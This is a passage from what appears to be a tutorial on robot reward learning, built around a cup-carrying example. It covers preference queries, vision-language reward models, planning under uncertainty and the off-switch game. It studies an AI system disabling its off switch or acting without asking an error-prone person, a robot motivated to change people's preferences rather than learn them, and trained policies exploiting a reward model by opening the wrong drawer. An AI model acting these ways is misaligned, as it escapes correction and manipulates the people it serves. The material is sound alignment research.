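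The third ambiguity is more serious. A person who dislikes spills (θ = 50) and a person who dislikes having a cup above the laptop at all (a penalty of 5 every time) behave identically. A lid that cuts the chance of a spill to 0.01 makes the short way worth −2.5 to the first person and −7 to the second, so only the first wants the robot to cross. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the reward can depend on what an action leads to, even perfect knowledge of the old behaviour sets no limit on the new expected reward wherever the transitions change.

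The ambiguity disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) then gives shaping as the only remaining ambiguity, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards in places the demonstrator never goes. But such a reward includes the old chance of a spill, so it would still be wrong once the cup has a lid. It is better to follow the rule for hand-written rewards and penalise the outcome, here the spill. This is an assumption about the person, which the builder can check by asking them.

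Comparisons have the same weakness as the rankings in the previous section. Both people in the cup task put the three certain outcomes in the same order, so if they never make mistakes, we can't tell from their answers whether θ is 5 or 50. Mistakes help distinguish the two values. With β = 1, a person with θ = 5 would choose a spill over the long way about 5% of the time, and a person with θ = 50 almost never would. Skalse and colleagues caution that this extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, so it is safer to include gambles in the comparisons.

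### Choosing the next question

A robot that can ask questions should pick one whose answer will tell it a lot about θ. The usual measure is **expected information gain**:

$$I=H(\text{answer})-\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,H(\text{answer}\mid\theta)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the person's answer. The second is high when the person would find the question hard even though they know their own θ. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot finds hard to predict.

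For the cup robot with an even prior and β = 1, some possible questions compare as follows.

| Would you rather have ... | Chance of the second option if θ = 50 | If θ = 5 | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| the short way or the same short way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a short trip without a spill or the long way | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| a short trip with a spill or the long way | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
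| the short way with a 0.1 risk or the long way | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| the short way with a 0.2 risk or a seven-step detour | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

The best question here is about a choice the robot will never face. It works because both people would answer it easily and in opposite ways.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that an earlier method, called volume removal, can rate the useless first question as highly as any other, because it chooses questions only by how hard their answers are for the robot to predict. In their studies with 15 people in two simulations and 12 with a real arm, participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier. Bıyık and colleagues also proved that a robot using information gain should collect demonstrations before asking questions, since it can then aim the questions at whatever the demonstrations left unclear. In simulation, one demonstration and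 10 questions did as well as 20 to 35 questions alone. Using three demonstrations instead of one made the results worse on the simulated arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give.

If the person's answers are perfectly reliable, each one rules out part of the range of possible weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) narrows the range this way, and the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

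Learning whether θ is 30 or 300 wouldn't help the cup robot, because it would choose the same route either way. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, therefore choose questions by how much the answer is expected to improve the robot's return. Without asking, the cup robot's best option is the long way, at −4. Asking about the 0.1 risk raises its expected return to about −3.46, because it will take the short way if the person says so. The question is worth 0.54 steps of waiting, so if asking takes one step, it isn't worthwhile for a single trip but is for several. Myers and colleagues' robot asks only when a question's value exceeds a set threshold. In a driving simulation, it scored higher with fewer questions than robots that asked at random or whenever they were uncertain. Their calculation of a question's value can be too low because it assumes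 that the robot won't ask anything else later.

### Telling the robot, and the person, what to attend to

All these methods assume that the person's earlier behaviour reflects everything they care about. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a full mug may concentrate on keeping it away from a laptop and forget how close the arm gets to people. The robot may then conclude that the person guiding it doesn't mind, and waste its first questions correcting the error.

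*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this by sorting the features into three groups before the robot asks anything. The robot keeps what it learned about features the person demonstrated carefully, discards what it learned about features the person neglected, and assumes that features irrelevant to the task have weights near zero. It then chooses questions by information gain, which favours questions about the neglected features. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

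In two simulated scenes, the sorted prior improved the reward of the robot's chosen paths by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard question selection. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where the demonstrations had neglected two features. Explanations helped less consistently. When only one feature needed attention, they helped at first but then made results worse, because a person who looks at one feature gives no information about how to weigh it against the others.

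Twelve people then tried the old and new priors, each with and without explanations, answering 10 questions in each of two tasks. The new prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Participants found questions with explanations easier but showed no significant preference for them. Some liked knowing what to look at, while others wanted to balance the features themselves. The researchers told participants what to want and gave the robot the correct sorting of features, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when people have their own preferences or the robot sorts the features wrongly.

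People can also give reasons for their preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of such reasons with a simulated robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task the larger cube was always the same colour, so comparing two runs couldn't show whether size or colour mattered. The researchers added a reason, "the cube is larger", and trained the reward model to predict each preference from the part of its representation that matched the reason. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the model still ranked the better run higher.

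| Training data and task | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, picking up | 60% | 82% |
| Two tasks, placing | 82% | 94% |
| Four tasks, picking up | 71% | 77% |
| Four tasks, pulling | 91% | 86% |
| Two tasks, picking up, camera images | 17% | 71% |

The 17% is well below chance because the model had learned to rely on colour, which indicated the wrong cube after the swap. The reasons helped in most cases but not all, as the pulling task shows. Not every answer needs a reason. In the two-task setting, the model still reached 78% on picking up when only a quarter of the comparisons had one.

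Hwang and colleagues generated all the preferences and reasons by computer, and every reason in the cube tasks was correct. A real person may give a reason that sounds sensible but isn't the actual reason for their choice, and this method would then train the robot to look at the wrong feature.

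## Using a trained model as the reward function

The methods so far need somebody to write, demonstrate or compare something for each new task. Many robotics researchers in 2026 instead use one trained model as the reward function for many tasks, usually a vision-language model, which is a neural network that takes images and text as input. The builder gives it a video of the robot and an instruction such as "carry the cup to the table", and it returns a score. Nobody writes down a spill penalty, so the builder can no longer look up θ. To find out how much the model penalises a spill, the builder has to show it videos of spills and compare the scores.

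In their November 2026 survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues sort 114 such methods by the question their output answers. The last column shows what each kind might return for a robot at the third position on the long way, one step from the table.

| Output | Question | Methods | In the cup task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | 12 | Not done |
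| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | 29 | 0.75 |
| Relative | Which of two runs or states is better? | 23 | Better than still being at the counter |
| Temporal value | Which stage is it in, or how much time or return is left? | 26 | One step left |
| Hybrid | Several of these at once | 24 | 0.75, and not done |

### Which outputs are rewards

A success signal is a reward in the MDP sense if the robot receives it once, on completing the task. An estimate of the return still to come is the value of a state, not a reward. It already includes every later reward, so adding it up over a run would count the same rewards repeatedly. It also depends on the policy the robot follows from that state. With the Bradley–Terry model, the builder can infer something about the returns of two runs from a preference between them, but still has to divide each return among the steps.

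A model's estimate of progress is the output most easily mistaken for a reward. For example, the model might score each position by the fraction of the route the robot has covered.

| | Short way | Long way |
|---|---|---|
| Progress after each step | 0.5, 1 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| Sum of progress | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Bonuses with progress as a potential | +0.5, −0.5 | +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 |
| Sum of bonuses | 0 | 0 |

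If the builder uses the progress score as the reward, the long way earns more for every θ because it has more steps. A robot that could pause would earn even more by stopping just short of the table and collecting 0.75 per step until the run ended.

Using progress as a shaping potential avoids this problem. The robot then receives the change in progress on top of a separate true reward. The bonuses cancel on both routes, as they do for any potential that is 0 at the table, so pausing gains nothing and the break-even value of θ is still 20. This holds even if the progress scores are wrong, as long as the builder uses the same score for a moment as the end of one step and as the start of the next.

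The drawback is that the progress model then gives the robot no new information about the person's wishes. The step penalty and θ have to come from the true reward. Builders often turn to a trained model because they don't have one, and the model's score then becomes the reward itself.

### Robometer

A widely studied example is Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues introduced in a paper of the same name in March 2026. The model has about 4 billion parameters. For each frame of a video, it estimates the robot's progress on the task and the probability of success. Given two videos, it also predicts which shows the task done better. Its training data include more than a million runs, many of them failures, from 21 kinds of robot.

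In a successful demonstration with T frames, the progress label for frame t is t/T, so the task counts as half done at the middle frame, whatever the robot is doing. This doesn't work for failed runs, so the developers use those in comparisons instead. A program assembles the comparison pairs without new human judgments. It ranks a successful run above a failed one with the same instruction, a run that matches the instruction above one that shows a different task, and a normal video above a copy that is partly played backwards.

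Training on comparisons as well as progress labels made the model much better at ranking runs by success. The developers measured how well final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful runs using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for a random order. It was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 when the comparisons also included failed runs. RoboReward, an earlier model that grades runs from 1 to 5, reached 0.50. A more common measure, the correlation between the score and elapsed time in successful videos, stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 and so did not reflect the improvement.

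The developers then used the model to train a real robot arm. With Robometer, the arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes on a single-stage task, and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. With RoboReward, it ended at 55% on the first task and 20% on the second. Each rate comes from only 20 trials, but the developers also saw why RoboReward did worse. It often gave its top score when the arm had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake.

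According to *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Robometer's training recipe adds up progress scores, but it subtracts a fixed penalty at each step and ends the run once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. If the penalty were 1, the highest possible progress score, no step could have a positive reward, so the robot could not increase its total reward by prolonging the run.

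### A benchmark with 27 evaluators

In a successful demonstration, progress and elapsed time rise together, so such videos can't show whether a score tracks progress or time. For the benchmark in their survey, Liang and colleagues collected 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, with all their failures and retries. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed or undone, and a program turned these marks into a reference score that falls when the robot loses progress. The annotators also recorded whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task. Four sets of videos separate success from things that usually accompany it.

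| Test | Example | What a good evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Action and effect | The robot makes wiping motions but the stain remains | Scores the run below one that removes the stain |
| Constraints | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Scores the run below a correct placement |
| Persistence | The robot shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over | Lowers its score when the shelf falls |
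| Visibility | The camera can't see the robot put an object in a drawer | Reports that it can't tell |

The 27 evaluators were 19 specialised robot reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models and one model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. The table shows selected results, all with a single camera. The F1 score is high only if an evaluator detects most losses of progress and raises few false alarms.

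| Evaluator | Ranking of final results (τ) | Detecting lost progress (F1) | Correlation with time in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, scoring whole videos | 0.695 | 0.366 | 0.898 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.572 | 0.252 | 0.915 |
| Robometer | 0.473 | 0.214 | 0.832 |
| RoboReward | 0.314 | 0.072 | 0.807 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.261 | 0.272 | 0.695 |
| A clock that ignores the video | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

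The best evaluators are good at judging finished runs. Given several attempts at the same task, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. All of the top tenth of runs by Robometer's score were full successes, compared with 93% of the top tenth by RoboReward's score and 47% of a random selection.

Tracking progress during a run is much harder. RoboReward's score didn't change on 73% of the steps where the reference score changed. The models had particular trouble when an object was carried to the wrong place, which looks just like progress. The general-purpose models detected at most 35% of the resulting losses of progress, and no specialised model detected more than half. Success on one test is also a poor guide to success on another. VLAC-Cut was the best specialised model at detecting lost progress from a single camera,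 yet it gave half of the failed runs in the first two tests a score typical of a success. Robometer did this for 9% of them and Flora-Rewarder for 3%.

No evaluator signalled that the decisive view was missing. On videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress on 55–99% of the steps when they compared two frames at a time. But the prompt for these comparisons allowed only "closer" or "further" as an answer. When the same models scored whole videos, their scores hardly changed, which is more sensible. The finding therefore partly reflects how the evaluators were questioned, since none of them had a way to answer "I can't see", an option the general-purpose models might have used.

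When a robot is being trained, a reward model can score a success as a failure if the camera view doesn't show the result. In one video, the robot correctly put a bottle opener in a drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the run a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which couldn't see inside the drawer. More cameras help models that have separate inputs for them. Five such models did better with one poor view and two others than with a single good view.

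### Training a policy against a fixed score

A reward model that ranks finished runs well can still mislead a robot that trains on it. Luo and colleagues trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. They kept the reward model fixed and used the simulator to check which drawer the robot had actually opened. They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the results table.

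| Reward in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Actual task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, other objects put back | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer's score made the robot better at the task and, by about the same amount, more likely to open the wrong drawer. Training on RoboReward's score had the same effect. A builder who looked only at the success rate would have missed the problem. Checking the reward model beforehand wouldn't have helped much either, because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer run, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

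The explanation lies in what training does to probabilities. Developers usually penalise a policy for moving far from where it started. Under this kind of penalty, the best policy gives each run ξ the probability

$$\pi(\xi)\;\propto\;\pi_0(\xi)\,\exp\!\big(R(\xi)/\lambda\big)$$

where π₀ is the initial policy, R is the score and λ is the strength of the penalty. Take the initial simulated rates above and suppose that successes and wrong-drawer runs both score 0.8, while all other failures score 0.2. With λ = 1, success rises from 17.2% to 24.9% and the wrong drawer from 14.1% to 20.4%. Both grow at the expense of runs in which the robot achieved nothing. A mistake doesn't have to outscore success to become more common. It only has to outscore the runs it can replace.

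A builder can test for this before training, using only the initial policy's runs. In a second task, where the robot had to stack one of two cubes, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated the mistake in the other two. The same reward model can therefore encourage or discourage a mistake, depending on what else the policy tends to do, which helps to reconcile this study with Robometer's own trials, where the arm learned to avoid moving the wrong object.

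They fix this by rendering each video again with every object the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, and scoring that version. The robot then gets no credit for moving the wrong drawer. This could be harmful for the cup robot. The instruction "carry the cup to the table" doesn't name the laptop, so if the robot knocked the laptop to the floor, the new video would still show it on the desk.

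### Whose preferences the score encodes

Robometer's progress labels contain almost no information about θ, because they record the order of frames in runs that somebody considered successful. If one demonstrator carries a cup over a laptop and another goes round it, both videos end with a label of 1. The person in the room contributes only the instruction. They could add "and keep the laptop dry", but the constraint test suggests that current models often miss violations of such constraints.

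A study of human judgments points the same way. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, compared three reward models with people who had watched real robots at work. The models put pairs of runs in the same order as the people 72–77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one video a robot spilled nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and two of the models kept raising their scores. (The researchers added up the scores over each run, which can favour slow runs, so some of the disagreement may come from the adding.)

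Other developers get preferences from a second model. In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) have a vision-language model compare videos in place of human annotators. They point out that a robot judged only on whether the nail goes in may hit it with the hammer's handle, which a comparison of videos can catch. Almost anyone would object to using the handle, but people differ in how much they would mind a wet laptop, and a video doesn't show how much a particular person would mind.

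Such labels can also contradict each other. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan et al., 2026) used a model both to score items from 1 to 5 and to compare them in pairs. In 20.15% of the pairs in the training data, the item that won the comparison had the lower score. The comparisons agreed better with human experts than the scores did, so the researchers made the smallest changes to the scores that removed every contradiction. This makes the labels consistent, but they still mostly reflect the labelling model's preferences.

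Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) return to human annotators in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, published in June. An annotator watches two complete runs, names the criteria that matter in their own words, such as "speed" or "carefulness", and picks the better run on each. This spares annotators from choosing an overall winner between runs with different faults. When a robot served toast, one run might use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another might use the spatula but drop the toast. Annotators gave noisy answers when asked which was better overall. For this task, they compared 295 pairs of runs and used 41 labels for their criteria.

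The reward model takes the name of a criterion as an extra input. It scores a run by adding one term per moment, and each term depends on the video up to that moment. Unlike progress, these terms are meant to be added, because the training fits their sum to the comparisons, so they are rewards in the MDP sense if the state includes the history. The policy learns to imitate recorded runs given their scores on every criterion, and the user then asks it for high scores.

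Across four real tasks, with 20 trials per method, this method succeeded 38 percentage points more often than the next best. In a simulated task of putting objects in containers, it scored 0.84 and ordinary comparisons scored 0.79, a difference within the margin of error. In another simulation, every demonstration of placing a nut on the right-hand peg was slow, but the robot learned to do it quickly by combining the speed of the left-hand demonstrations with the right-hand target.

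Naming the criteria doesn't determine how to trade them off. A person can prefer one cup run for its speed and another for keeping the laptop dry without revealing whether avoiding a spill is worth waiting 5 steps or 50. Whoever chooses the target scores makes that decision, and Torne and colleagues list choosing them automatically as an open problem. The method at least lets the person in the room choose the scores and change them without retraining the robot.

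### Which errors matter for which use

Liang and colleagues conclude in their survey that the harder a robot optimises a score, the more accurate the score has to be. The evidence above supports this, with one qualification about shaping.

| Use | Errors that do little harm | Errors that do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering data or ranking finished runs | Missing a setback in the middle of a run | A high final score for a failure |
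| Stopping a run that is going wrong | A poor ranking of finished runs | Missed setbacks and false alarms |
| Shaping potential beside a true reward | Almost any, though learning may be slow | A potential that isn't zero where runs end |
| Reward for training a policy | Mistakes that score no better than the runs they could replace | Mistakes that look like progress |

The survey counts reward shaping among the most demanding uses of a trained model because the policy optimises against the model's score. This classification is right when the score is all or part of the true reward. It is too strict when the score is only a potential whose contributions cancel out and the builder has a separate reward for the outcomes.

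Few of these models output a measure of their uncertainty. Robometer computes a probability for each of ten levels of progress but outputs only the average, so an even split between "barely started" and "nearly finished" gives the same result as certainty that the task is half done. The survey mentions one model that keeps the whole distribution, one that gives less weight to doubtful matches, and one that can answer "unanswerable" when a video doesn't fit its reference demonstration. Nobody had tested whether the first two become less confident when the camera can't see the task, and the third responds to a mismatch with the demonstration rather than to a missing view.

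Even if such a model were well calibrated, its output would express uncertainty only about what happened, such as whether the laptop is wet, and not about θ. To give the cup robot a belief about θ, the builder could treat the model's score as a proxy reward and ask the person about spills.

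## When uncertainty about preferences changes the best action

A robot that is uncertain about θ should often choose its route as if it were sure. If it can't learn anything more about θ before the task ends, it can replace its belief with a single average reward function without losing any expected reward.

### Planning on the average reward

Suppose the cup robot thinks θ is equally likely to be 50 or 5. The short way is worth −2 − 0.1θ, which is −7 in the first case and −2.5 in the second, for an average of −4.75. Using the average θ, 27.5, in the formula gives the same value. The long way is worth −4 in both cases, so the robot should take it.

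Ramachandran and Amir proved that this shortcut works in any MDP. A fixed policy π takes the robot through each state a certain expected number of times, with later visits discounted. These numbers depend on the policy and the transitions, but not on the reward. If we write them as a list w(s, π) for a robot starting in state s, the value of the policy is each state's reward multiplied by its number of visits, added up. Averaging over the robot's belief then gives

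$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}(s,R)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[w(s,\pi)\cdot R\big]=w(s,\pi)\cdot\mathbb{E}[R]$$

The right-hand side is the value of π under the average reward, so the best policy for the average reward is also the best policy for the uncertain robot. It has the smallest expected shortfall compared with a robot that knew the true reward, too, because nothing in the policy can change what that better-informed robot would achieve. (Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for many ways of combining the shortfalls from different starting states. The proof only covers adding or averaging them, and the result can fail for the others.)

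The proof depends on value being linear in the reward. Value isn't linear in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, so a robot that is unsure about those can't simply plan with their averages.

Planning with the average reward can also lead to a different choice from planning with the most likely reward. If the chance that θ = 50 is 0.4, the most likely θ is 5, which favours the short way. The average θ is 23, which favours the long way, with a reward of −4 compared with −4.3 for the short way. A robot that plans with the most likely θ ignores a large loss because it is slightly less probable than a small gain.

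Researchers disagree about which estimate to use. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean when the posterior has several separate peaks, because the highest peak may not represent the rest. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Choi and Kim that favours the most likely reward. Both could be right, because the theorem evaluates policies using the robot's own belief. If that belief comes from a poor prior or a poor model of how people choose, the mean may do worse in practice.

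### Asking before acting

The theorem no longer applies if the robot can learn something about θ before it chooses. Its route then depends on what it learns, which depends on θ, so the number of visits to each state is no longer independent of the reward.

At even odds, a robot that gets a truthful answer will take each route half the time, with an average value of −3.25. That is 0.75 better than always taking the long way, so the robot should ask if asking costs less than 0.75 steps of waiting. (The earlier figure of 0.54 was lower because that person sometimes answered wrongly.)

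Let p be the probability that θ = 50. The robot is indifferent between the routes at p = 1/3, where the average θ is 20. When p is lower, a truthful answer is worth 3p because it can prevent a bad crossing. When p is higher, the answer is worth 1.5(1 − p) because it can prevent an unnecessary detour. The value peaks at 1 when p = 1/3, although the robot is most uncertain about θ at p = 1/2, because the value depends on how likely the answer is to change the route and how much that change is worth.

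Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the general result, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. If E is the evidence that might arrive and f is an option, then

$$\sum_{E}P(E)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}[f\mid E]\;\ge\;\max_f \mathbb{E}[f]$$

If evidence about the person's preferences is free, the expected value of choosing after seeing it is at least as high as the value of choosing now, since the robot could always ignore the evidence. This assumes that the robot maximises expected value and always updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

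"Free" also means that asking doesn't change the options or the person's preferences, which may not hold for a robot that talks to people. If the cup robot could persuade someone with θ = 50 that a wet laptop matters little, lowering θ to 5, the best achievable return would rise from −4 to −2.5. A robot that counts this as an improvement has a reason to change people's preferences instead of learning them.

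### A cautious robot

A robot may also depart from the average because its builder wants it to avoid bad outcomes. In the Lavaland study, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning on the mean would throw away the uncertainty they had worked to compute. That is why their robot planned for the worst case. For a whole run ξ, the rule is

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\;\min_{\theta}\;R_\theta(\xi)$$

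Take a robot that puts the chance of θ = 50 at 0.2. The average θ is 14, so the short way is better on average, −3.4 to −4. But the short way is worth −7 if θ turns out to be 50, while the long way is never worse than −4, so the worst-case rule picks the long way. (The robot still averages over whether the cup spills. It is pessimistic only about θ.)

The drawback is that the worst-case rule ignores how likely each θ is, so the robot would choose the long way even if the chance of θ = 50 were one in a million. Losey and O'Malley use a milder version, in which the robot plans for the worst of its mean estimate and the values one standard deviation above and below it. Under this rule, the cup robot switches to the long way once the chance of θ = 50 exceeds about 7%.

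| Chance that θ = 50 | Likeliest θ | Average θ | One standard deviation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Short | Short | Short | Long |
| 0.2 | Short | Short | Long | Long |
| 0.4 | Short | Long | Long | Long |
| 0.6 | Long | Long | Long | Long |

Worst-case planning is harder to compute. The worst θ depends on the whole run, so the robot can't score one step at a time, and the problem is no longer an ordinary MDP. The Lavaland robot avoided this by choosing the worst θ separately for each square. This method is more pessimistic, but it was much more reliable in tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, because a single sampled reward function only had to be pessimistic about one type of terrain rather than all of them.

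Ellis and colleagues avoid the difficulty by choosing one cautious reward function before the robot sets out. Their ground robot learns a reward weight for each type of terrain from demonstrations, with lower weights for terrain it should avoid more. If its uncertainty about a weight is below a threshold, it uses the average weight, and otherwise it uses the lowest weight the builder allowed. The robot can then plan with standard methods. In simulation, it stayed off the dangerous terrain completely in two of three test scenarios, and in all three it spent less time there than robots using related methods.

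Caution can make a robot less willing to ask questions. If θ is 50, the worst-case robot takes the long way and gets −4 whether or not it asks, so it won't give up any reward for an answer. If the answer might be wrong, the robot would rather not commit to following it. Neth describes the same tendency in other decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes. A robot that follows one of these rules may refuse even free information, because the evidence could be misleading.

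### A common unit and a common zero

Averaging two reward functions assumes they are in the same unit. In the cup task, each step of waiting lowers the reward by 1 under both values of θ. Suppose the builder instead divides each reward function by its own spill penalty, so that its largest weight is 1.

| | θ = 50 | θ = 5 | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way, one step = 1 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
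| Short way, one step = 1 | −7 | −2.5 | −4.75 |
| Long way, one spill = 1 | −0.08 | −0.8 | −0.44 |
| Short way, one spill = 1 | −0.14 | −0.5 | −0.32 |

The short way now has the higher average reward. Neither person's preferences have changed, but the hypothesis that θ = 5 now counts ten times as much in the average, relative to the other hypothesis. The worst-case rule also switches to the short way, because the worst outcome is now making the person with θ = 5 wait. A builder could accidentally cause this change by normalising every candidate reward to the same range.

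We can't learn which unit is right by watching the person, because they have only one θ and so never choose between a step of waiting under θ = 50 and a step of waiting under θ = 5. Using steps as the unit means judging that a step of waiting is equally bad in both cases. That seems reasonable for one person whose feelings about a laptop are unknown. It is less obviously reasonable if the two values describe two kinds of customer, one of whom may be in much more of a hurry.

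If the robot asks, its choice of route no longer depends on the unit, because it then needs only the best route for one θ. But the unit still affects how many steps it should give up to ask. With the spill as the unit, a truthful answer is worth only about 0.27 steps instead of 0.75. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) run into the same problem in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* when they try to include a penalty for communication. They have to define the penalty for a message relative to the person's utility for some outcome, because comparisons between options reveal no absolute scale.

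The worst-case rule also requires rewards under different values of θ to be measured from a common zero. Adding a constant to both routes' rewards under one value of θ doesn't affect the choice of a robot that averages over θ, but it can change the choice of a worst-case robot. If the builder measures rewards relative to the short way, the short way scores 0 under both hypotheses, while the long way scores +3 if θ is 50 and −1.5 if it is 5, so the worst-case robot takes the short way. If the builder instead measures relative to the long way, the long way scores 0 under both hypotheses, while the short way scores −3 if θ is 50 and +1.5 if it is 5, so the robot takes the long way.

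Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points in Lavaland: the robot's starting position, its typical experience on the designer's training map, and a measure of how much reward all the possible runs offer. The training map worked best, probably because the test maps resembled it, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation. Another option, minimax regret, is to compare each route with the best one for each θ. The long way falls short by at most 1.5 and the short way by at most 3, so the robot takes the long way. Unlike the plain worst-case robot, this one would give up some reward for an answer, because the answer would reduce its largest possible shortfall to zero.

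### Letting the person veto the plan

A person can also provide information by stopping the robot. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which the robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's objective is to maximise the person's utility, which is 0 if the robot is off and an unknown amount U if it carries out the plan.

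If the cup robot plans to take the short route and a veto would make it take the long one, then U is the difference in value between the two routes.

| Robot's choice | θ = 50 | θ = 5 | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross without asking | −3 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Take the long way without asking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the short way and wait | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Waiting is worth 0.75, the same as a truthful answer, because a veto from someone who never errs is a truthful answer. For any belief about U, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

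$$\Delta=\min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\;\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}$$

The first quantity is the benefit of good plans the person lets through, and the second the harm from bad plans they stop. Neither can be negative, so a robot serving a perfectly rational person never does better by disabling its off switch. If it thinks the plan could be good or bad, it does strictly better by leaving the switch alone, however confident it is that the plan is good.

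The result depends on the robot treating the veto as the person's choice. If the robot instead models the person as part of the environment and a veto as a random event, being switched off gives it no information about U, and waiting never beats the better of the other two options. This is another reason to model the person as a decision-maker rather than as part of the transition function.

### When the person makes mistakes

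Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε. If θ is equally likely to be 50 or 5, a mistake loses 3 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, an average of 2.25. The value of waiting falls to 0.75 − 2.25ε, which reaches zero when the person is wrong a third of the time. As the robot becomes more confident, a lower error rate is enough to make waiting a bad idea.

| Chance that θ = 50 | Route without asking | Value of waiting if ε = 0 | Waiting is worthwhile if ε is below |
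|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Long | 0.75 | 33% |
| 0.2 | Short | 0.6 | 33% |
| 0.05 | Short | 0.15 | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | Short | 0.03 | 2% |
| 0 | Short | 0 | Never |

In Neth's example, a digital assistant is 90% sure its user would like a certain hotel. Booking it straight away is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. But if the user gives a misleading answer more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant should book without asking.

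Sometimes this is how the robot should behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. For a belief about U that follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

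Here π^H is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, and C is the event that they overrule the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person's permission depends closely on how good the plan is. The second is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

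Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, so that it keeps asking, lowers the value it provides, especially when it has many possible actions. Suppose the chance of θ = 50 is 0.05 given the evidence, but the builder sets it to 0.5, and the penalty for waiting for permission is half a step. The robot will wait because it calculates an expected benefit of 0.75. The expected benefit given the evidence is only 0.15, so the person loses an average of 0.35 per trip.

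A robot with too little uncertainty about a person's preferences has no incentive to defer. In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, robots learned a person's utility from 30 noisy preferences and then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. A robot that kept only its most likely estimate never deferred. Robots that kept a probability distribution sometimes did, and how accurately they had computed the distribution made little difference. Most of the trained reward models in the previous section output a single score, so this is a practical problem for them.

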